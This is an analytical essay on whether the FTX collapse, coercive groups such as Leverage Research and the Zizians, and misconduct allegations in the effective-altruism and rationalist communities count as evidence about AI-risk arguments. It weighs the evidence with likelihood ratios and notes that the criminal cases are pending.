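The FTX Future Fund was the main channel for Sam Bankman-Fried's giving in 2022. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and longtime leader in effective altruism (EA), ran it. In less than nine months it gave more than $160 million to EA causes, according to TIME, and about $33 million of that went to organisations connected to MacAskill. It gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $1.2 million to an Oxford research institute.

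AI safety received a minority of the money, alongside work on pandemics and on expanding EA. The exact share depends on how one classifies grantees such as LessWrong, which covers many subjects besides AI. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $6.5 million from FTX sources in 2022. Bankman-Fried's largest payment to anyone working on AI was Alameda's investment of about $500 million in Anthropic that year, roughly three times what the Future Fund gave to all its causes.

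The fund also published forecasts. In September 2022 it put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15 per cent, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives, and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind. Inviting such criticism is good practice, but there is no sign that the fund sought similar scrutiny of its only important donor. The fund collapsed within two months.

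### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

Trouble at Alameda started within months of its launch. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, told TIME that the firm did not know how much money it had. She said Bankman-Fried treated the company's own capital and the money it traded with as "one pool". Colleagues who tried to introduce ordinary financial controls kept finding shortcuts, some of which he had hidden.

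In early April 2018, four Alameda executives confronted Sam Bankman-Fried. A planning document for the meeting, which TIME reviewed, accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. It also said he would lie for his own gain. The executives offered to buy him out if he resigned and threatened to leave if he did not. He listened in silence, walked out, and refused the next day. All four left, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees.

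Around the time of the meeting and in the months after it, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy and had a large say in its AI grants. They said that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and had registered himself as Alameda's sole owner after agreeing to hold 40 per cent. At least three people spoke to MacAskill himself. By the end of 2018 senior figures were discussing by email whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the Centre's board, and one wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Semafor published part of this story within days of the bankruptcy, well before TIME's investigation, in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.

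Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019 and kept MacAskill's support. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to him as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

TIME's reporters had documents from the period and interviews with seven people, so there is little doubt that leaders received warnings. The evidence about how they reacted is weaker. Bouscal said that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. Bouscal was standing beside Mac Aulay in an airport during the call, but she was not part of the conversation and was giving her impression of it. She was also Mac Aulay's close friend and former partner. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not reply.

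Nobody who gave a warning claimed to have foreseen the fraud. They had no evidence of a particular crime, and prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after the early staff had left. *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, an EA Forum post by one of those staff, restates TIME's case in three steps: the early employees knew enough about Bankman-Fried's character to predict that something bad would happen, they told EA leaders, and the leaders did too little about it. The first step is weaker than it sounds, because "something bad" could have been a lawsuit, an ugly bankruptcy or another mass resignation, and many dishonest executives never steal from their customers.

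There were other reasons to discount the warnings at the time. According to TIME, some EA leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her years at the Centre. Start-ups also often lose staff in bitter quarrels, with each side blaming the other. The following years seemed to prove Bankman-Fried right, as a firm that supposedly could not keep track of its money became part of a business that experienced investors valued at $32 billion. Someone sensible who half believed the complaints in 2018 might have decided by 2021 that Bankman-Fried had matured or hired better accountants.

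But that defence covers only part of what happened. The complaint came from the entire rest of the management team, committed effective altruists who gave up their jobs over it. A company can outgrow sloppy accounting, but lying to colleagues and investors reflects a person's character, and later success does little to disprove it. Leaders could also have accepted Bankman-Fried's grants cautiously without recommending him to others. They did not need to predict a fraud to see that they should not vouch for him without reservation, as MacAskill was doing by 2022. If the warnings count against anyone's judgement, they do so mainly because leaders vouched for him despite them, rather than because leaders failed to predict the fraud.

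The leaders also had a financial motive to give Bankman-Fried another chance. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have done so if he had not been so rich. Money can bias how anyone interprets ambiguous evidence, however capable they are, and concentrated funding raises the same problem for beliefs about AI.

### What anyone could see in public

Some reasons for caution were public before FTX collapsed. In 2022, a writer using the name Sven Rone entered an essay in an EA contest for criticism of the movement. The essay, which did not win, argued that EA gave too little attention to the conflicts of interest created by relying on a few very rich donors, and on cryptocurrency money in particular. In April 2022, Bankman-Fried explained on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast how a token with no real use could attract more and more money, and the columnist Matt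 Levine replied that Bankman-Fried seemed to be describing a Ponzi business.

A month earlier, Cowen had interviewed Bankman-Fried and asked whether he would repeatedly take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would. The expected value rises by 2 per cent each round, or about 22 per cent after ten rounds. The chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. A charity whose donor says he would keep taking such bets should expect him to go broke at some point, even if he never breaks a law.

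Ordinary statistics also suggested that Bankman-Fried's fortune was fragile. A 2013 study by Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin found that 18 of 40 Bitcoin exchanges had already closed. So people close to the Future Fund could have missed this visible risk as well as his hidden theft. When the money vanished, the fund's staff resigned and said that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Grantees had already hired people and signed leases in reliance on those promises. It is unclear how much the staff could have done about this, since Bankman-Fried decided when to hand over money and the fund had no endowment, but they could at least have told grantees to plan for the fund's disappearance.

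### Inquiries and reforms

In December 2022, Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, commissioned an outside investigation by Mintz, an American law firm. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures released a summary, not the full report. The finding is reassuring about the leaders' honesty, though few critics had accused them of knowing, and TIME noted that nobody alleged crimes by senior EA figures. The finding does not answer the harder question of why people who had received detailed complaints about Sam Bankman-Fried kept promoting him.

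The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into the British arm of Effective Ventures in the same month. When it announced the inquiry in January 2023, it said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees. It wanted to know whether they were protecting the charity's assets and meeting their legal duties, which is a different question from whether they were good judges of a donor.

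The reforms were mostly structural. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would pay the FTX bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. It also said that it would break up, with the Centre, 80,000 Hours and its other projects becoming independent organisations. MacAskill and Beckstead both left its boards.

Separate boards should help somewhat, because when one small group oversees many projects, a single misplaced friendship can put all of them at risk. The reforms do less to prevent a failure like the one in 2018, when complaints about a donor went to his friends and to people whose projects stood to gain from his money. It would be better to send such complaints to someone with the authority to investigate and no stake in the result.

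### The investors who also missed it

People who were paid to examine FTX did no better. Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's most successful venture firms, wrote its investment of about $214 million down to zero. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, lost $275 million after about eight months of checks. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan lost $95 million. These institutions had financial statements, lawyers and a strong interest in judging FTX correctly. Their failure is good evidence that a capable outsider using the usual methods would probably have missed the fraud.

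The comparison with FTX's investors excuses EA's leaders less than it seems to. A venture fund expects many of its investments to fail and sizes them accordingly, and Sequoia told its own investors that FTX made up less than 3 per cent of the main fund involved. EA had staked more on Bankman-Fried by making him one of its best-known representatives and planning its growth around his fortune, so its leaders had more reason to look closely. There is also no public evidence that FTX's investors had heard the warnings that MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky heard in 2018, so the investors' mistake shows only how hard the fraud was to detect without such warnings.

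### Cowen's argument and the replies to it

In *A simple point about existential risk*, a short Marginal Revolution post from November 2022, Cowen observed that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He was therefore sceptical that they could predict existential risk in general, in far more complex and distant systems. He added that many real sources of such risk come down to hubris and human frailty, and that he would sooner invest in talent and good institutions than in fine-tuned predictions.

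The argument has some appeal because the fund's leaders claimed to be good at noticing unlikely disasters that other people ignore. Missing a fraud would not count against a dentist's skill at dentistry, but these leaders gave away money based on forecasts of rare catastrophes, and failing to foresee the sudden collapse of their own organisation is a failure at something that at least resembles that work.

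Alexander answered the argument with a parody, and commenters on the EA Forum objected directly that detecting fraud and forecasting AI are different skills. A seismologist whose accountant robs her has missed a danger much nearer than the next earthquake, but nobody would trust her less about earthquakes. A fraudster works to deceive the particular people who might catch him. Catching him takes access to accounts or a sharp sense of character, and nobody needs either to check the public arguments for AI risk.

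This reply is right about technical forecasts. Beckstead trusted the wrong man, but that is almost no evidence about whether neural networks will acquire unintended objectives. Cowen's post also uses "existential risk" for both a charity's running out of money and the danger to humanity, which makes the two forecasts seem more alike than they are.

The reply works less well for the parts of AI safety that depend on judging people. Someone has to decide whether a company's safety promises are sincere, whether its chief executive can be trusted with a very powerful system, and whether departing staff are complaining out of resentment or because something is wrong. The last of these decisions closely resembles the one EA leaders faced in 2018. Carlsmith's fourth premise, that people will deploy systems which then seek power and do great damage, also depends partly on how careful the people in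 charge will be. Cowen's remark about hubris and frailty fits here better than his headline point does. It suggests that the people around the fund paid too little attention to ordinary human failings, and those failings could make AI more dangerous and forecasts about it less reliable.

Cowen's argument also draws a conclusion about a group from evidence about individuals. "Hardly anyone associated with Future Fund" covers a handful of staff and advisers, plus perhaps a wider circle of people who recommended grants. Most AI safety researchers never assessed Bankman-Fried. A biologist who accepted a grant from the fund was in the same position as an employee who hasn't audited their employer.

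### What the failure is worth as evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of good judges of character would miss a fraud like FTX's, and 99 per cent of poor judges would. The likelihood ratio for poor judgement is then 0.99 divided by 0.95, or about 1.04. Missing the fraud would therefore be very weak evidence of poor judgement, because nearly everyone would have missed it.

Private warnings change the figures. A good judge who hears that a donor lies to colleagues and hides things from investors has a fair chance of acting on it, while a poor judge will usually carry on. If 60 per cent of good judges and 90 per cent of poor judges would still go wrong, the ratio of poor to good is 1.5. The table adds two other possibilities, and its last column assumes a starting chance of 30 per cent that the person is a poor judge.

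| Assumed situation | Good judges who go wrong | Poor judges who go wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of poor judgement, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private warning | 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 31% |
| Vague warnings | 85% | 95% | 1.12 | 32% |
| Specific warnings from several people | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Specific warnings that most good judges would heed | 30% | 90% | 3 | 56% |

The figures in the last column come from converting 30 per cent to odds of 30 to 70, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a percentage. The rows are alternatives, so multiplying 1.04 by 1.5 would count the same mistake twice.

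On these figures, the warnings matter much more than the collapse. The size of the fraud made the episode famous but adds almost nothing to the case against the people it fooled, so the critics' usual emphasis is a little off. The case depends on how specific the warnings were, how credible the people giving them were, and what the listeners did next. Someone who thinks the 2018 complaints looked like a typical start-up quarrel will choose the second row, while someone who thinks half a firm's staff would not leave without good reason may prefer the fourth. The third seems about right for leaders who heard the complaints directly, though MacAskill's unreserved endorsement in 2022 moves his case towards the fourth.

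Even then, the ratio applies only to judgement of character. Its relevance to AI forecasts depends on how often the two abilities go together, which is where Cowen and the forum commenters actually disagree. Suppose that 30 per cent of good AI forecasters are poor judges of character, against 45 per cent of bad ones. With the figures in the third row, 69 per cent of the good forecasters would go wrong about a donor like Bankman-Fried (0.7 × 60 per cent plus 0.3 × 90 per cent), as would 73.5 per cent of the bad ones. The ratio for being a bad AI forecaster is then about 1.07. It would be 1 if the two abilities were unrelated and 1.5 if they were the same ability. Cowen's argument depends on a strong link between them, but neither he nor the commenters offered data on its strength.

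The larger ratios also apply to very few people. TIME names three who received the warnings: MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky. All three had influence over which AI research was funded, so their judgement matters to the field's choices as well as its reputation. The first row is the relevant one for a safety researcher who knew of Bankman-Fried only as the source of a grant.

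## Coercive groups in and around the rationalist community

The harmful-ideas argument relies less on FTX than on a few small groups whose members broke down, mistreated one another or, in one case, allegedly killed people. Critics usually bring up four cases: the research nonprofit Leverage Research, the Burning Man camp Black Lotus, the circle around MIRI and CFAR in which Jessica Taylor had a breakdown, and the Zizians. People usually call such groups cults, but a more exact term is "high-demand group", meaning one that claims most of its members' time, loyalty and private life. The circle around MIRI and CFAR may not fit even that description, and people who were there still disagree about it.

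### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011, and it kept its original form until 2019. Its small research groups worked on projects as varied as writing about the broad course of human history and starting a cryptocurrency called Reserve, but much of the effort went into a general theory of psychology, which researchers called Connection Theory. According to Brennan, they used it to chart how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fitted together. They also practised "belief reporting", in which someone firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. This caused problems because people began to act on the results. Someone who reported that they did not love their partner might end the relationship, even though the report reflected only a passing irritation.

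Connection Theory turned out not to explain everything, so researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices. Some concluded that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Many researchers later came to think that the occult was a real and powerful way to influence the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic, and by the end factions were fighting one another with rituals.

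Zoe Curzi's 2021 essay brought much of this to public attention. She wrote that the people who examined her mind in long sessions also had power over her working life, and that colleagues thought they might be the only group able to save the world. She described lasting psychological symptoms after she left. Anders replied within days in a public letter. He expressed sympathy and did not deny that she had suffered. Leverage later published the results of its own inquiry, which included both good and bad experiences.

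An organisation's inquiry into itself is weak evidence about how bad things got, but Brennan's interviewees also describe a mixed picture. Some research groups stayed more or less normal to the end. In others, there was no single wrongdoer, and a trainer who broke a colleague down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks from her own sessions. Several witnesses describe the long sessions and the talk of demons, so those accounts are fairly secure. It is much less clear how many people suffered lasting harm, and all of the evidence is testimony rather than court findings.

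Leverage was trying to change the world mainly through psychology rather than AI safety. Many of its researchers felt that they were among the most important people who had ever lived. Brennan discusses that feeling alongside the stakes of AI, but does not show that people at Leverage had any particular forecast about AI in mind.

### Black Lotus

Members of Black Lotus borrowed ideas from a role-playing game, *Mage: The Ascension*, to talk about cutting through social convention and taking charge of their own lives. Brent Dill supposedly understood these ideas best, which gave him a lot of control over everyone else. One former member thought Dill's teachings about human nature were more harmful than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. According to Dill, people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, men do almost everything for sex, and women do almost everything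 to get resources for their children. When an outsider was popular, Dill would find or invent a way that person exploited the weak. The former member took a long time to trust people again.

When a follower complained about his behaviour, Dill asked a few others what they thought, then sent one who agreed with him to talk to the person who had complained. If each follower has a one in four chance of siding with Dill and he asks four of them, the chance that at least one takes his side is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. The person who complained then hears only from a supporter and never learns that other followers thought Dill was wrong.

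The camp also did some people good. One member had spent years in a dead-end job before Dill put him in charge of construction, and he found he could run a team of a dozen people through sixteen-hour days. Another still cherishes memories of the camp when Dill was away. Both stories suggest that Dill was largely responsible for the trouble.

Brennan calls Dill an "alleged rapist" and cites no criminal case, so the sexual allegations remain unproven. CFAR's role is better established because CFAR admitted it. In 2018 a panel that handled disputes among CFAR's alumni considered complaints about Dill and did not exclude him. After former partners published their accounts, CFAR banned him and later explained what it thought it had done wrong.

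People could join Black Lotus without having a view about AI. Some stayed close to Dill because of consequentialist reasoning, which judges actions only by their results. Dill persuaded them that he was an extraordinary genius who would do fantastic things for the world once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, it would be worth devoting almost any amount of their time, money and emotional energy to relieving his depression. People also justify sacrifices for AI safety by pointing to enormous future benefits, but in this case the benefits were supposed to come from Dill's own talent.

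### The accounts from MIRI and CFAR

Taylor was a researcher at MIRI until 2017 and had a psychotic break later that year. She published her account within days of Curzi's and argued that much of what Curzi described had parallels at MIRI and CFAR. Several of her colleagues expected AI to kill everyone, perhaps soon. They also thought careless talk about how to build advanced AI could bring it closer, so researchers kept their work secret, sometimes from one another. Taylor described growing afraid of what her own thoughts and actions might do. During the break she believed she was evil and had done immense damage to the world.

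Her account suggests a mechanism that would be specific to AI risk. Anyone who thinks an idea might help to destroy the world has a reason not to discuss it with outsiders, who are often best able to point out that a fear has become excessive.

Readers on LessWrong disputed the account at length. Some objected that Taylor had made MIRI and CFAR look more like Leverage than they were by copying the structure of Curzi's essay. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and member of the community, put more of the blame on a circle of MIRI's critics with whom Taylor and some others who had breakdowns spent time. Taylor rejected his description of that circle, and he later qualified parts of it. Nobody seriously doubts that Taylor had a breakdown, but the cause is hard to settle because psychosis often first appears in early adulthood, when many people joined these organisations.

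Brennan's description of CFAR is fairly reassuring. In the past its staff sometimes failed to keep course design, management and therapy separate. But they tested new techniques mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the ones that did not seem to make workshop participants happier or better off. CFAR had no equivalent of Leverage's eight-hour sessions. Taylor is one of the few people Brennan quotes by name, so Brennan's study and Taylor's 2021 account are not fully independent.

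AI risk beliefs were more central to the MIRI case than to Leverage or Black Lotus, because MIRI existed to act on them. But the harm was mental illness and estrangement, and there is little evidence that anyone deliberately controlled anyone else.

### The Zizians

Jack LaSota, the blogger known as Ziz, is a transgender woman in her mid-thirties. Courthouse News' *Judge continues trial of two radical ‘Zizian’ followers for attempted murder* (2025) reports that her group has roughly ten known members. Authorities call her the leader. According to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report, her lawyers say that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Reporters describe the members as young, very intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights,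 gender identity and AI. The group seems to have started from much the same worry as other rationalists, that AI endangers humanity.

News reports nearly always link the group to six deaths, and some call them six murders. Two of the six were members of the group. The landlord, Curtis Lind, shot and killed Emma Borhanian during the 2022 attack on him, and a border agent returning fire in Vermont killed Felix Bauckholt. The other four were Lind, Richard and Rita Zajko, and David Maland, a border agent.

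Prosecutors say the attack on Lind was an ambush. Three members lived in converted box trucks on his land in Vallejo, California, and the sheriff was due to evict them two days later. One of them, Suri Dao, asked Lind to help with a leak. When he bent down, someone hit him on the head, and he woke with a samurai sword through his body and the three standing over him with knives. Lind survived and was due to testify against Dao and Alexander Leatham, but he was killed in January 2025. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with his murder.

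The Vermont shooting came after days of surveillance. Bauckholt and another member, Teresa Youngblut, had drawn attention at a motel by wearing black tactical-style clothing. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) gives the federal firearms bureau's version, in which agents ordered the pair out of their car and Youngblut fired at Maland without warning. Her lawyer, Steven Barth, says that agents forced the two out at the end of a 36-minute stop and that at least one agent fired. He complains that prosecutors have shared only limited evidence in 18 months. His motion asks the judge to make police preserve their phones and recordings. This evidence could show which account is closer to the truth.

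On 24 June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents on New Year's Eve 2022, her thirtieth birthday. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that, according to the prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, she had fallen out with her parents and become involved with the Zizians that year. Her mother had texted her on the day of the killings to say she was sorry about the rift. Late that evening, a neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving and a high-pitched voice that seems to shout "Mom". Police found two shell casings near the bodies.

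WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native* reports that Zajko denied the killings in a 20-page handwritten letter in 2025. In court filings, she has suggested that her father shot her mother and then himself. That fits poorly with the report in VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) that police found no gun at the house. But the case against her is circumstantial. Rouse admitted that "we don't have a smoking gun", said he did not know who her accomplices were, and found it hard to speculate about a motive.

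LaSota does not face a murder charge. Police arrested her, Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner complained about people living in trucks on his property. She then faced state charges over drugs, guns and trespassing. She also faces a federal charge of possessing guns, including a .50-calibre rifle, while a fugitive (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition*). At a hearing in March 2026, her lawyer said that she might be mentally unfit for trial and that she had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring (CP24, *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed*, 2026). LaSota said she wanted to represent herself. By November she was set to do so (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

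Most of the other cases have moved slowly. In February 2026, seven members were in jail awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. One got out on bail later that month (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026, *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity*). The table gives the latest reported status for each defendant.

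| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland, assault on two other agents, two gun charges (federal, Vermont) | Pleaded not guilty; possible death sentence; no deadline for pre-trial motions in July 2026 | Vermont Business Magazine |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents (Pennsylvania); lying to buy guns (federal, Vermont); guns, drugs and trespassing (Maryland) | All pending in June 2026 | VTDigger |
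| Jack "Ziz" LaSota | Guns, drugs and trespassing (Maryland); guns while a fugitive (federal, Maryland) | Representing herself in the federal case, November 2026 | Fenton |
| Daniel Blank | Guns, drugs and trespassing (Maryland) | Pending in June 2026 | ABC News |
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind, murder over Borhanian's death (California) | Trial postponed several times; Dao's case suspended for competency hearings in February 2026 | WHYY |
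| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind (California) | Awaiting trial in February 2026 | WHYY |

Press reports up to mid-November 2026 record no conviction for any of the six deaths. Dao and Leatham are charged with Borhanian's murder on the theory that they took part in the attack that led Lind to shoot, and are therefore responsible for her death. A conviction would not mean that either of them killed her directly.

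The reported circumstances of the deaths are an eviction, a witness who was about to testify, a family quarrel and a traffic stop, none of which involves AI. A critic who says fear of AI drove these people to kill is therefore relying on acquaintances' accounts of the group's ideas, and most of that evidence comes from Brennan.

### What Brennan's ten interviewees described

Brennan's article appeared in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan interviewed people associated with Leverage, Black Lotus, the Zizians or similar groups, as well as people who knew the community's early history. Brennan's personal ties to several interviewees probably made them more candid, since the community is often hostile to outside reporters. The same ties may have made some criticisms awkward to publish.

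Ten interviews are enough to describe how a group went wrong, but not how often that happens. People who agree to talk to a friend about a bad group are unlikely to be typical of its members. The interviewees were also looking back, and people who know that a group ended badly tend to remember ordinary events as sinister. The evidence is weakest for the Zizians, because the group has no former members to interview. Brennan admits that any claim about the group's inner workings is speculative, and it is safer to apply that caution to its motives too, although Brennan calls the evidence about them "unequivocal".

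The interviewees' explanations mostly concern ordinary life in the groups. People usually check whether an idea is reasonable by seeing how others react to it. Someone who meets four people who believe a strange idea and no one who criticizes it will feel that everyone believes it. Several interviewees said that a new Zizian would disappear from the internet for a few months, and that friends would next read about them in the news as a murder suspect.

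Much of the isolation at Leverage was accidental. Researchers lived together to save money, and they made friends and dated within the group. Leverage arranged their meals and transport and handled their post. When the sessions brought on a mental health crisis, Leverage looked after the person. Each arrangement seems kind, but together they meant that a researcher who fell out with colleagues could lose a job, a home and a therapist at once. Some who left could hardly cope outside the group.

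Many people who joined the worst groups were already poor, traumatised or mentally ill, and transgender people whose families had cut them off were especially likely to join. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups inside and outside the community, told Brennan that two people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, depending largely on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

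Secrecy removed another check on Leverage's research groups. Each group normally kept its work from the others, so the healthier groups could not see what was happening in the worse ones. The worse groups began to suspect sabotage, sometimes by demons, and withdrew further. Leverage was also reluctant to fire anyone, and moved people between groups when they were suffering or hurting others.

With their time freed by isolation, members of the troubled groups spent hours analysing one another's motives. One person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed selfish intentions towards one's comrades. According to Brennan, almost any small conflict seems profound and unsolvable after five hours of this. Nothing outside the conversation can disprove a theory about someone's hidden motives, because a denial can always be treated as further self-deception.

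The strongest part of the study is its comparison with groups that turned out well. Benton House also demanded a lot of its members, and some were struggling when they arrived. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed, and he got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. But he spent his days learning to drive and to program, and he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. Similarly, at Leverage, the people building a cryptocurrency did better than the people running ten-hour sessions. A program either runs or fails, so people who spend their days on tasks like this regularly find out when they are wrong.

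Healthier people may have chosen the practical projects, in which case the tasks helped less than this comparison suggests. Blume's story suggests that the tasks helped at least somewhat, since he was as vulnerable as many people who fared worse.

### Whether belief or coercion came first

According to Brennan, many academics who study abusive groups treat the beliefs as secondary. On this view, the leader controls people through manipulation, threats, sleep deprivation and isolation, and the doctrine gives everyone a respectable reason for what is happening. Brennan names no scholars, but the view has a long history. For *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small doomsday group in the Bay Area. They found that close friendships with members mattered greatly in converting curious people, who often accepted the doctrine after they had come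 to like the group's members.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their own groups were different and that the beliefs were the main cause of the harm. Brennan agrees, and argues this most firmly about the Zizians, who had defended their unusual ideas about decisions for years before any violence.

Snyder is the best evidence for Brennan's position. He had hardly met LaSota, so he could not have been living under her control. If he killed Lind because of what he had read on her blog, belief was enough to move him without coercion. But he is awaiting trial, and neither the killing nor the motive has been proved. Many other people also read the blog and never hurt anyone, so something besides the ideas must distinguish him from them.

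Comparing different parts of Leverage supports the academics. The whole organisation shared Connection Theory, but the damage was worst where people practised it on one another for hours. Similarly, Black Lotus kept using its borrowed vocabulary when Dill was away, yet was apparently pleasant then. If the ideas alone had done the damage, both differences should have been smaller.

The interviewees were there, so their opinions deserve some weight. But people who admire clear reasoning may find it easier to say that an argument misled them than that a manipulative friend did. The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Beliefs can shape what a group does to people, while isolation and exhaustion affect whether members can still object. That seems to describe Leverage well. Beliefs probably mattered more in the Zizians' case, although the trials may change that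 assessment.

### Which belief did the damage

With a partial exception for MIRI, the belief most closely connected to the harm in each case was not an estimate of AI risk. At Leverage it was a theory of the mind, and at Black Lotus it was a cynical view of human motives and faith in one man's genius. In the Zizians' case, Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory in which a person should always escalate when threatened.

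A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Under the usual rule, someone who receives a threat considers what will happen from then on, and gives in if doing so is less bad than the punishment. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI worked on rules under which a person instead asks which general policy would turn out best, given that other people can often predict it. A blackmailer who can tell that somebody will never pay has nothing to gain by threatening them, so a policy of never paying can be sensible, even though refusing will hurt if a threat comes anyway.

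Suppose a blackmailer wants $100 and can do $1,000 of damage. A person who always pays loses $100. Always refusing loses $1,000 whenever it fails to deter the threat, so it is cheaper on average only if it deters more than 90 per cent of threats. The Zizians, as Brennan describes them, went beyond refusing and responded to threats with attacks. Against a landlord or the police, this is a terrible policy even by the theory's own standards. It deters almost nothing, because a sheriff with a court order will not stay away just because a tenant has privately resolved to fight. An eviction is also not blackmail, because the landlord wants the land back whatever the tenant's policy is.

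The theory is connected to AI safety, since MIRI studied such rules partly to understand how advanced AI systems might reason. But none of Carlsmith's six premises depends on it, so a reader could reject this whole branch of decision theory without changing the estimate of AI risk.

The stakes of AI had a less direct effect, and Brennan describes two ways they did harm. One is through despair. A person becomes convinced that AI will probably end humanity soon, and other work then seems pointless. Most people lack the skills for AI research or policy, so many fail to find a way to help. Some join any project that claims to matter and put up with bad treatment there. Others decide that people will die because of their own depression or procrastination, and submit to session after session in the hope of a cure.

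Believing that the fate of the world is in question can also lead to grandiosity, because everything the believer does can seem momentous. Someone familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that the story was attractive because it was one "in which they matter" and in which doing strange things was justified. He thought it could also make an argument about the dishes feel about as serious as a gunfight with police.

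Both effects are plausible, but true beliefs can also do harm, so neither effect is evidence that the risk estimate is too high. Someone convinced that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of extinction will feel the same dread whether the true figure is 50 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Seeing that dread therefore doesn't help anyone tell which figure is right, and the likelihood ratio is close to one.

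A subtler worry is that people may hold on to a high estimate of AI risk because it makes their lives feel important. That would make their agreement weaker evidence, and it is part of the larger question of whether people defer to one another about AI. Blume's case is a reason not to give this worry too much weight here, since he believed in the same stakes and ended up with an ordinary job.

### Whether the community had rejected these groups

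Defenders of the community say these groups were splinters that rationalists had rejected. This defense is most convincing for the Zizians, since the community had disowned LaSota years before the first killing. However, she and several of her followers had first been drawn to rationalist circles.

The argument that the community rejected its coercive groups is weaker for Black Lotus. Dill was a familiar figure among rationalists, and CFAR's own panel could have excluded him but did not. The community rejected him only after people publicly described harm they said he had done to them, which is better evidence of how it responds to publicity than of how well it notices abuse.

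Leverage grew up beside the rationalist community as a separate organisation, not a splinter group, and helped organise some of the early EA conferences. Many rationalists thought it odd and kept their distance. Defenders of the community are right that rationalists did not run Leverage and could not have closed it.

The defence does not apply to MIRI and CFAR, because they were the community's central institutions and nobody rejected them. A defender has to argue that Taylor misjudged the cause of her breakdown, or that CFAR's methods were much milder than Leverage's. Brennan's account supports the claim about CFAR, at least for its workshops.

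Rejection can also make a bad group worse. Leverage's staff avoided parties where they had to defend their employer, and so lost touch with some of the few outsiders who might have told them that something was wrong. Brennan therefore advises rationalists to stay friends with anyone whose group seems to be going bad, and to let those friends talk about other things.

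## Sexual misconduct and workplace complaints

The coercive groups mostly formed at the community's edges, but complaints of sexual misconduct and mistreatment at work more often concern its ordinary settings, such as conferences, shared houses and small nonprofits. A few concern people who helped run its main institutions. The most important allegation for the harmful-ideas argument is that people excused misconduct because they expected AI to end the world.

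### TIME's investigation

In February 2023, seven women connected to EA told TIME that men in the community had harassed, coerced or sexually assaulted them. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others involved, with friends the women had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time. Most of the incidents happened in the Bay Area.

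The allegations vary widely in seriousness. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said that men at EA gatherings tried three times in one year to talk her into polyamorous relationships, in which people openly have several partners, and shamed her when she refused. Sonia Joseph, who was 22 and starting out in AI research, said that a prominent man nearly twice her age told her over dinner that "pedophilic relationships" were a good way to pass on knowledge. Another woman, who had dated the same man, alleged that he once tried to begin a sex act while she was asleep. A fourth woman said that an influential figure arranged her flight to Britain for a job interview, put her up in his home, and told her he had needed to masturbate before seeing her.

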